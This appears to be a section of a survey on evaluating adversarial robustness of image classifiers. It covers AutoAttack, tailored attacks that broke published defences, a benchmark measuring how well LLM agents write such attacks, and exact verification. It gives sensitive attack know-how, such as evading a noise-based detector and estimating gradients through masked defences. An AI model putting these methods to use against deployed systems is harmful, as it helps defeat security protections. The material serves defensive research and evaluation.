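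Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published robust networks, five of them from RobustBench or the papers behind it. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every network, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because these failures show only that the search got stuck at an unlimited budget, where Auto-PGD's first step pushes every pixel to black or white. The same search may still work well within eight colour steps.

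### Accuracy at every budget

In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues published a way to check some of those alarms in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Their sets of smallest-change attacks trace accuracy across all budgets, using code from the Adversarial Library and a new version of Auto-PGD that looks for the smallest change. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images each, under four norms.

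A program builds each set by starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding the attack, restart or target class that raises optimality most per use of the network. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 uses per image, and each larger set contains the smaller ones. Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, where average optimality was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17.

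Pintor and colleagues flagged a network by Stutz and colleagues. Auto-PGD had left it with 90 percent accuracy, and the unlimited attack had failed on all ten images. The alarm was justified, since Scionis and colleagues tested a network from the same paper and both AutoAttack and their own attacks reduced its accuracy to zero at 8/255. They also tested a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, another group on the flagged list. AutoAttack left it with 61.9 percent accuracy, and a long search with the largest new set of attacks did not lower that figure.

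At the usual single budgets, the new sets are not clearly better than AutoAttack. With 12,000 uses of the network, they matched or beat it on 29 of the 30 networks under L2 but on only 13 of the 30 under L∞. On the 13 networks held back for testing, AutoAttack lowered L∞ accuracy by 0.2 points more on average, and it used the network at most about 6,700 times per image.

Scionis and colleagues report a stronger result over whole curves: their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks, even under L∞. However, they had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and joining the points with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

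The curves matter more for ranking defences. Scionis and colleagues score each network by dividing the area under its curve by the area under an ideal curve, in which every image has the largest distance that any tested network achieved. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the same three networks lead by this score and by accuracy at 8/255, but their order changes, and one by Gowal and colleagues moves from third place to first.

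The rankings differ much more under L2. A network that Jiang and colleagues trained against L1 attacks ranks 14th of 20 at the usual budget of 0.5, with 62.2 percent accuracy, but third by the area under its curve. A network by Wang and colleagues is more accurate than one by Maini and colleagues at 0.5, by 70.3 to 58.9 percent, but less accurate at larger budgets.

The curve is more informative than either number used to rank the networks, because a reader can look up the result at the budget that matters for a given use. The area gives weight to large changes, including some that may alter what the picture shows, so a network can rank higher by area without resisting small changes any better.

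Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 uses already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more searching can only lower the new curve. But the established curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further, so this shortcut could wrongly reject a new defence. The attacks in the pool all follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they do not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

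## Attacks written for one defence, by people and by AI agents

A fixed set of attacks works only against weaknesses that its designers foresaw. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers in which an extra network processes each image before it reaches the main classifier. A randomised group of these classifiers kept about 90.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, far above anything on the RobustBench leaderboard. An attack designed for the combination reduced accuracy to about 18.2 percent. The extra network had masked the gradients. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, could partly get around the masking, but the randomness stopped it too.

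A tailored attack begins with the finished defence. Athalye and colleagues define it as one where the attacker knows how the defence works and has to respect only the agreed limits, such as the perturbation budget. If the inventor then changes the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account. Athalye and colleagues compare a final tailored attack to the test data in machine learning, which researchers should not use until they have finished adjusting their system.

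### The 2019 guidance

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the source of several rules in earlier sections, tried to turn this experience into a procedure. The nine researchers who wrote it included Nicolas Papernot, who had helped invent defensive distillation, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break it. They kept the document open to corrections through a public code repository. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without tailored attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". Their other advice includes the following:

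- Run at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label. Either may succeed where masked gradients stop PGD.
- Add random noise of the permitted size. Noise is a weak attack, so a network that fails under it has an obvious problem.
- Don't count nearly identical attacks as separate evidence. Several variants of PGD will usually fail for the same reason.
- Remove the parts of the defence one at a time, to find out which of them provides the robustness.
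- Compare the results with earlier defences and explain any large difference. If a well-known defence scores far below its established figure, the tester has probably set it up badly.
- Check that the tailored attack does better than all the others. If it does worse, it doesn't suit the defence.

Most of these checks help a tester notice that an attack has failed, but none of them provides one that would have worked. To design that attack, the tester has to understand the particular defence.

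### Thirteen defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose inventors had tried a tailored attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check how good those attacks were, they attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences again. Every defence was substantially weaker than its inventors had reported. The inventors of twelve accepted that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

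The paper's summary suggests that the inventors of all thirteen defences had tried tailored attacks, but in the detailed chapters Tramèr and colleagues report finding no such analysis for three of the defences. The evidence about badly designed tailored attacks therefore comes from ten defences at most. They also chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. They did report on every defence they had selected.

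The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of six of the defences under L∞ attacks.

| Defence | Budget | Inventors' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50 | 32 |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57 | 43.9 |
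| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55 | 37 |

The last three defences kept a fair amount of accuracy, but it came from adversarial training. ME-Net randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. It kept 32 percent accuracy with adversarial training, while a network of the same design kept more than 40 percent with adversarial training alone. Mixup inference blends the image with other images before classification. The adversarially trained network it uses had 42.5 percent accuracy without any blending, so the defence added almost nothing.

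To account for Mixup's random choices, its inventors ran several attacks that each failed, then averaged the resulting images. The average usually fails to fool the classifier too. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the blending step inside the attack, so that each gradient reflected several random blends.

### Attacks with the wrong aim

A defence called "The Odds are Odd" detects adversarial images by adding noise to them. It assumes that noise barely changes the logits of an ordinary image but changes those of an adversarial image a lot. Images made by standard attacks do behave this way. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the network is unusually confident on the images it produces, and that confidence drops sharply when noise is added. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the label.

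The inventors had tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, but that still produced overconfident images. Tramèr and colleagues changed the aim of the attack. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and looked for an allowed change to the original that gave nearly the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \ \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

An image with the same logits as an ordinary cat image also has the same confidence. The inventors had reported that the defence detected 71.4 percent of attacks at 8/255. Its simpler version detected 17 percent of the new images, and a version with ten kinds of noise detected 10 percent. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial images, so it flagged unaltered images more often than adversarial ones.

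Asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to break, and Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected it to be robust. It uses one detector per class, each trained against attack, and in one version the detector with the highest score determines the label. The inventors' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2, adding 4 to both raises the attack's loss by 4 but leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, which cut accuracy from 55 to 37 percent. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one further point, and they thought a much better attack was unlikely.

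In other cases, the inventors' own results already suggested that their evaluation was flawed. The defence based on error-correcting codes combines several networks, each of which learns to sort the ten classes into two groups. Its inventors reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at an attack budget of ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. They cited their graph of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The code passed the networks' outputs through an unnecessary series of exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these steps and using the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to below 20 percent at ε = 0.031. Targeting every wrong class, with five restarts each, reduced it to below 5 percent.

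### One defence from claim to break

k-Winners-Take-All is the defence by Xiao and colleagues that also caused trouble for AutoAttack. Its inventors set out to make gradients useless. An ordinary network passes each layer's outputs through a simple function such as the rectified linear unit. This defence instead keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

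Suppose a layer's outputs are 3.00, 2.99, 1.00 and 0.50, and $k$ is 1. The next layer receives 3.00, 0, 0, 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the next layer's input jumps to 0, 3.01, 0, 0. The gradient describes only what happens between such jumps, so it contains no information about them.

Xiao and colleagues reported their best results for a version in which each layer kept a tenth of its outputs. They claimed 13.1 percent accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0 percent for an adversarially trained one.

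Tramèr and colleagues began by reading the defence's paper for weak points. The gradient attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Those that minimised the L2 norm did almost as well under an L∞ budget as the L∞ attacks, which suggested that the L∞ attacks weren't working properly. To check for masked gradients, the inventors had transferred adversarial images from a separately trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. But two copies trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, and adversarial images often fail to transfer between them. Nobody had tried an attack that used the defended network's own outputs.

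The first experiment was PGD with 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. The testers then plotted the gap between the two leading logits as they moved an image in a random direction. The gap stayed level for a short distance, jumped, and stayed level again, even though the image changed by at most 0.1 percent of the pixel range. Each gradient was valid only within one of these tiny steps.

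The remedy was to measure the slope over a wider area. If an attacker adds random noise δ with standard deviation σ to the image, the average loss varies smoothly with the image even where the loss itself jumps. The attacker can estimate the gradient of that average from values of the loss alone. A standard formula uses $M$ noisy images in opposite pairs:

$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[L(x+\delta_j, y) - L(x-\delta_j, y)\right] \delta_j.$$

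For example, a single pixel might have the value 0.49, with a loss that is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The true gradient at 0.49 is zero. Noise of +0.02 moves the pixel to 0.51, where the loss is 1, and noise of −0.02 moves it to 0.47, where the loss is 0. Because the loss is higher at 0.51, the attacker raises the pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as one that compares losses, but the formula in their paper averages the network's own gradients at the noisy points. The description in words is probably the right one, because in the one-pixel example all of those gradients are zero, and so is their average.

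They used 20,000 noisy images at each of 100 steps, with a noise standard deviation of 8/255. This meant running the network two million times per image, compared with 5,000 in Square Attack. Accuracy fell to 0 percent for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, the standard test, had left a network of this type with 18.5 percent accuracy, so it had exposed most of the problem but not all.

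The defence had also undone the benefit of adversarial training. PGD failed to find the most damaging changes to images during training, just as it did during testing, so the network never learned to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in ME-Net.

Tramèr and colleagues built all thirteen attacks from published methods, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that tailored attacks "cannot be automated".

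### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a two-part defence that scored well on AutoAttack without adversarial training. The defence is based on the observation that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the values in the network's middle layers still look mostly like those of a dog.

The first turns each photograph into four versions, measuring 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly alters its contrast and colour, and enlarges it to the original size. The network receives the four versions together as one image with twelve colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this with the small, constant movements of the human eye.

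The second part lets several layers of the network each predict the label, and combines their logits with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's logits, subtract the highest that any layer gives to that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the $k$-th highest value, and answer with the class that comes out on top.

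Suppose an attack has fooled one of three layers, which gives "dog" a logit of 0 and "car" a logit of 20, or (0, 20). The other two layers give (5, 1) and (4, 2). Averaging the logits gives 3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so the one fooled layer decides the answer. The first step of CrossMax changes the pairs to (−20, 0), (0, −4) and (0, −2). The second step changes nothing, because the highest value for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the network correctly answers "dog".

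Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78 and 51 percent, which beat the best earlier results by roughly 5 and 9 points. They also offered as evidence that the changes they made to images to fool the network looked to people like features of the target class instead of noise, as one would hope from a network that classifies images roughly as people do.

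In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published an attack tailored to the defence. They attributed the defence's success against AutoAttack to masked gradients. In the paper's first version, they reported that their attack left the defence with almost no accuracy. But Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget.

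The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its own change within 8/255, but measured that change from the previous round's image instead of the original. When Fort reran the code, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. Zhang agreed with this diagnosis on the day Fort wrote to him, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later. Comparing each returned image with the original would have caught the mistake, and would also catch the scaling errors that are easy to make with attack libraries.

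The correction weakened the result without reversing it. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, best figures without adversarial training | about 72 | about 48 |
| AutoAttack, on the version that Zhang and colleagues attacked | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Corrected tailored attack by Zhang and colleagues | about 11 | about 14 |
| Fort's own tailored attack, on a stronger version | – | over 20 |

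The last two rows don't contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues had attacked a version based on a public demonstration, while Fort used predictions from all 54 layers of a large network. Fort calls his figure preliminary and describes the remaining robustness as "non-trivial". That description is reasonable for a network without adversarial training, since an ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy at this budget. But his figure is less than half of what AutoAttack had indicated, and about half of what the best adversarially trained networks achieve on CIFAR-100.

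Fort also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the defence within the budget, one changed from a house to a road and the other from the sea to a mountain. The audience chose from a short list of labels and mostly gave the same wrong answers as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues found similar images among the failures of their record-setting network, so the effect is probably real. But two chosen images and a restricted list of answers can't show how common it is, and they don't explain a fall from 48 to 14 percent.

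### SABRE and its evaluation code

SABRE's inventors tested their defence incorrectly. SABRE filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the SABRE paper for 2024. The paper claimed that the defence reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 percent at 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) identified reported results that no correct test could produce, such as accuracy of about 92.66 percent at ε = 0.5. On a set of spoken commands, the network was more accurate under PGD (95.68 percent) than on unaltered recordings (83.57 percent).

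The filter was differentiable, so an attacker could use its gradient directly. The evaluation code instead applied BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a worse substitute. When Carlini changed the one line responsible, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5 percent, and to zero with 100 attack steps instead of 7. The same correction reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero.

The inventors then released three revised versions, and Carlini attacked each of them. The first rounded the pixels with a function that was supposed to be differentiable, but its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The second rounded them in a way that made the gradient zero. He used BPDA against the first and ignored the rounding when attacking the second, and both attacks again reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. The first revision worked better on MNIST, because turning every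 pixel black or white provides some protection. His attack succeeded on 21 percent of the digits, while earlier researchers had reported 13 percent for such rounding alone.

PGD raised accuracy to 100 percent on the third revision. When Carlini reversed the direction of the steps, accuracy fell to 4 percent. He couldn't explain why the gradient pointed backwards. The inventors did not check the images he sent them.

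Part of the dispute was over the term "adaptive attack", which usually means an attack tailored to a particular defence. The inventors had written that SABRE resisted adaptive attacks. They counted AutoAttack as adaptive because it picks the most successful of several attacks for each image, and it did no better than PGD. They considered attacks designed for SABRE outside the scope of the paper, and excluded attacks without gradients because they assumed an attacker who uses gradients. Carlini replied that such an attacker can always ignore the gradients and look only at the loss. A claim limited to a fixed list of attacks isn't false, but it could also be made for many older defences.

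Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images of the SABRE paper, pointed it to particular passages, and asked for one thing that looked wrong. It identified both impossible results. However, finding a suspicious number is much easier than writing an attack.

### Can AI agents write the attack?

Carlini and Tramèr wrote that tailored attacks cannot be automated, and five years later they helped to measure how much of the work AI agents could do. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run code, and choose its next action from the results. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents 75 defences for such agents to break.

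Of these, 51 are real research code. To find them, the team searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted on a large preprint server over ten years. A simple word-based classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 that might describe defences. The team then selected by hand 211 clearly different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. The team reproduced 46 papers, which yielded 51 implementations because some papers contain several defences and others have more than one published version.

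The other 24 are exercises from a course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had written at Google to teach how to test robustness. They are also published defences, but rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Security researchers call such exercises "capture the flag" challenges. Including both kinds lets the benchmark separate the difficulty of the attack from the difficulty of the code.

For each defence, the agent gets the code, a working way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. The budgets are the customary 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A program then runs the defence on the altered images and counts it as broken if its accuracy is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

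This criterion is rough because it ignores what the inventors claimed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3 percent, so it would count as broken if an attack lowered its accuracy below 43.65 percent. The lowest accuracy under attack on its public leaderboard is 44.00 percent. A slightly better attack would "break" a network whose robustness claim has held up well for years. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy of every defence under attack instead of a single count. They also warn that their versions of some defences may not use the best settings, so breaking one in the benchmark does not settle whether the original defence works.

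General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore built an agent that follows the same four steps as a human attacker:

1. Write a function that takes an image and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, replacing any step that blocks the gradient.
3. Attack with FGSM, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

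The table shows how many of the 51 real defences each model got through each step in the first version of the study, from March 2025.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues presented the final scores at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The strongest combination of agents broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 percent and 30 percent. Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises, almost as many as Opus 4, but only 13 percent of the real defences.

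### Why research code was harder

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, mostly before it had begun any attack. In 20 cases it never got the defence running in the required form, and in another nine it could not make the defence differentiable. The relevant code was often buried among a thousand irrelevant lines. Many defences also altered the image with ordinary Python code, which the agent had to rewrite as operations that a gradient can pass through. For some defences that use randomness, the agent rejected a correct solution because its outputs were not identical between runs.

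The agents also had trouble with old code. Sixteen of the defences used the first version of TensorFlow, which Google has since redesigned. No model broke any of them, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

The remaining 11 failures had more to do with the attack itself. In one case a step blocked the gradient, so the agent invented a substitute that merely added up the pixel values. This ran without an error but was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a fix. Tramèr and colleagues had done this part of the job by plotting the loss, forming a hypothesis and designing a new attack around it.

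Published papers had already broken some of the defences, and a model might have memorised those attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memorisation had helped much, because giving the model the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate. Giving it the paper that described the defence didn't help either, and sometimes made it do worse.

An agent's success is easy to verify, and an attempt cost about $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, so it would make sense for inventors to run such an agent before publishing a defence. A failed attempt is weak evidence of robustness, because the agent may not have managed to run the code.

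The 2025 scores probably understate what agents can do now. When the agent's model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of real defences it could run rose from 15 to 31, and the number it broke rose from 6 to 11. Later models are much better at working with unfamiliar code, so they can probably get past many of the obstacles that stopped the 2025 agents. Results from software security also suggest this. *ExploitGym* gives agents an input that triggers a known flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asks them to turn it into a working attack. Two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on 157 and 120 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks require agents to understand large, messy programs, but not to work out why a gradient is misleading, so they don't show how many image defences the same models could break.

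## Attack results compared with exact verification

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists within the budget, so on a small enough network it can show how loose that bound is.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake were the first to compute the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST network under an L∞ budget. Mixed-integer programming is a standard technique for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

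### One unit as a set of constraints

Most of the arithmetic in a network is already linear, except for the rectified linear unit, which turns its input $x$ into $y = \max(x, 0)$. To describe this unit with linear constraints, the verifier first computes the lowest and highest values, $l$ and $u$, that $x$ can take under the budget.

Suppose a unit computes $x = 10p_1 - 10p_2$ from two pixels that both have the value 0.5, and ε is 0.05. Each pixel can then lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, so $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The verifier adds a yes-or-no variable $a$ and writes

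$$y \le x - l(1-a), \quad y \ge x, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \ge 0, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the two values of $a$ reproduce the two halves of the unit exactly. Setting $a = 0$ gives $y \le 0$ and $y \ge 0$, so $y$ must be 0, and because $y \ge x$, $x$ can't be positive. Setting $a = 1$ gives $y \le x$ and $y \ge x$, so $y$ must equal $x$, and because $y \ge 0$, $x$ can't be negative.

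If the unit also added 2 to its input, $x$ would lie between 1 and 3. The unit would then output $x$ whatever the attacker did, so the verifier would need no yes-or-no variable for it.

### From one unit to a whole network

The verifier writes such constraints for every unit. It adds the allowed range of each pixel and the condition that some wrong class gets a higher logit than the true one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the pixel values among them form an adversarial example. If it shows that no such values exist, it has certified the image.

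To avoid trying every combination of yes and no, the solver first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If even this looser problem has no solution, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, considers $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ separately, and repeats the process on each half. In the worst case, the work doubles with every uncertain unit.

In practice, only a small fraction of the units are uncertain. The main MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 4,804 units, but at ε = 0.1 only about 121 of them, on average, could be either active or inactive. For more than 95 percent of the images, the solver finished without splitting on any of them. Checking all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors.

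### How much PGD missed

On that network, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the 10,000 test images, including the 1.89 percent that the network misclassified without any attack, and certified the rest as robust. PGD had found 4.11 percent. It missed 27 images, so it gave a robust accuracy of 95.89 percent when the true figure was 95.62 percent.

The table gives this and other results as percentage accuracy. "Certified training" means training that minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The last column gives the accuracy that earlier, faster proof methods guaranteed.

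| Network | ε | Unaltered images | PGD | Exact | Earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training | 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 84.59 |
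| CIFAR-10, small network | 2/255 | 60.86 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 8/255 | 27.07 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | 21.48 |

The first four rows show networks of the same design, each trained for its own perturbation budget. PGD's error grows from 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1 to almost 10 at ε = 0.4, where PGD failed to find an adversarial example for about 43 percent of the correctly classified images that had one within the budget.

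The CIFAR-10 rows show ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 1.6 points on the small network and 0.8 points on the residual one. Both networks came from certified training, and the residual one had low accuracy even without an attack, so these small gaps are weak evidence of PGD's accuracy on the much better networks of the RobustBench leaderboard.

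PGD nearly always succeeded when an image had an adversarial example close by, but its success rate fell sharply when the nearest one was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts somewhere from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and such places are probably rarer when the nearest example is barely within ε. They used a single random start per image in this analysis, so restarts would probably have found some of the examples PGD missed. They also pointed out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that its adversarial examples mostly lie just within ε.

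### How far the Carlini–Wagner attack overshot

Exact verification can also check attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a classifier. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack and used a complete verifier called Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would also work. They repeatedly halved the range containing the true minimum until they knew it to within 0.001.

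The Reluplex verifier was slow, so the comparison used an MNIST network with only three layers of 24 units, which still had 97 percent accuracy. Ten digit images were each paired with all nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases. Under the L∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of them. In those 38, the change found by the attack averaged 0.042, and the smallest change that would work averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the attack came within about 12 percent of the minimum on average.

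That is a good average for an attack that offers no proof, but in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the change the attack had found. In these cases, the gradient had at first led away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a more distant one. Starting from a random point nearby didn't help much. A small step in the right direction did, but only the verifier could supply that direction. The averages for the ordinary network also leave out more than half the cases, because Reluplex didn't finish them, and the cases it did finish tended to need smaller changes.

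Carlini and colleagues also used the method to test adversarial training. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, the training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can undo that gain on those images, because the verified minimums don't depend on the attack used. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the minimum got smaller.

### Faster proofs from linear bounds

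Incomplete verifiers give up the guarantee of an answer in exchange for speed. Many of them, including DeepPoly and CROWN, enclose each uncertain unit between two straight lines:

$$\alpha x \ \le\ y \ \le\ \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For the unit in the example above, the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. The method carries these lines through the layers until it has a linear lower bound, in terms of the pixels, on the true class's score minus a wrong class's score. The minimum of this bound is easy to find because it occurs with each pixel at one end of its range. If the minimum is positive for every wrong class, no allowed change can alter the label. DeepPoly sets each α to 0 or 1. α-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, adjusts the bounds by following a gradient.

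If the value is negative, the image may still be safe. Suppose the true class leads by $0.3 + y_2 - y_1$, where $y_1 = \max(x, 0)$, $y_2 = \max(2x, 0)$ and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Since $y_2$ is never smaller than $y_1$, the lead never falls below 0.3. But the linear bounds treat the two units separately. At $x = 0$ they allow $y_1$ to be 0.5 while $y_2$ is 0, so the best lead they can guarantee is −0.2. No image produces those values, because both units output 0 at $x = 0$, so the failed proof does not give an attacker an adversarial example.

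Splitting on the sign of $x$ solves the problem. If $x$ is zero or negative, both outputs are zero and the lead is 0.3. If $x$ is positive, the lead is $0.3 + x$. Combining linear bounds with splits like this makes verifiers complete again, and the best current ones work this way.

Without splits, the bounds can be very loose. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete method certified less than half the true L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example. The last column of the table shows that bounds can also be loose on networks trained to be easy to certify. At ε = 0.4, the earlier proofs underestimated robust accuracy by 13.5 points, while PGD overestimated it by a smaller amount.

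### What verifiers can handle now

Verification time depends more on the number of uncertain units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image for the MNIST network with 121 uncertain units, and 136 seconds for a network of the same design that was trained on PGD adversarial examples and had 546. The residual CIFAR-10 network has 107,496 units but took only 15 seconds, because its training had left fewer than 2 percent of them uncertain.

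Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show that without such training, verification quickly gets harder as networks get deeper. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on three ordinary MNIST networks at ε = 0.03. The verifier timed out on 0.4 percent of images for the network with two layers of 256 units, 7 percent for the one with four layers and 15 percent for the one with six.

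Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, tried to find the largest safe budget for each image, allowing the verifier up to an hour per query. For twelve fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, they bounded it tightly in all but 2.6 percent of cases. On CIFAR-10, the verifier often gave no answer at any budget. This happened for 62 percent of images on one network trained with PGD and 60 percent on a residual network trained with FGSM. The researchers conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

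Results from the annual verification competition are more favourable, partly because many of its problems have few inputs. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. On residual networks for CIFAR-100 with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN solved 80 percent of the problems within 100 seconds each, after the test's organisers had removed the easiest ones. It also solved all 18 problems on an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, although some of those let the attacker change only one pixel.

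Certified robustness on CIFAR-10 is still much lower than the robustness estimated from attacks. Ladner and colleagues report results for recent networks with certified training. α,β-CROWN checked these networks on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | ε | Unaltered images | Certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
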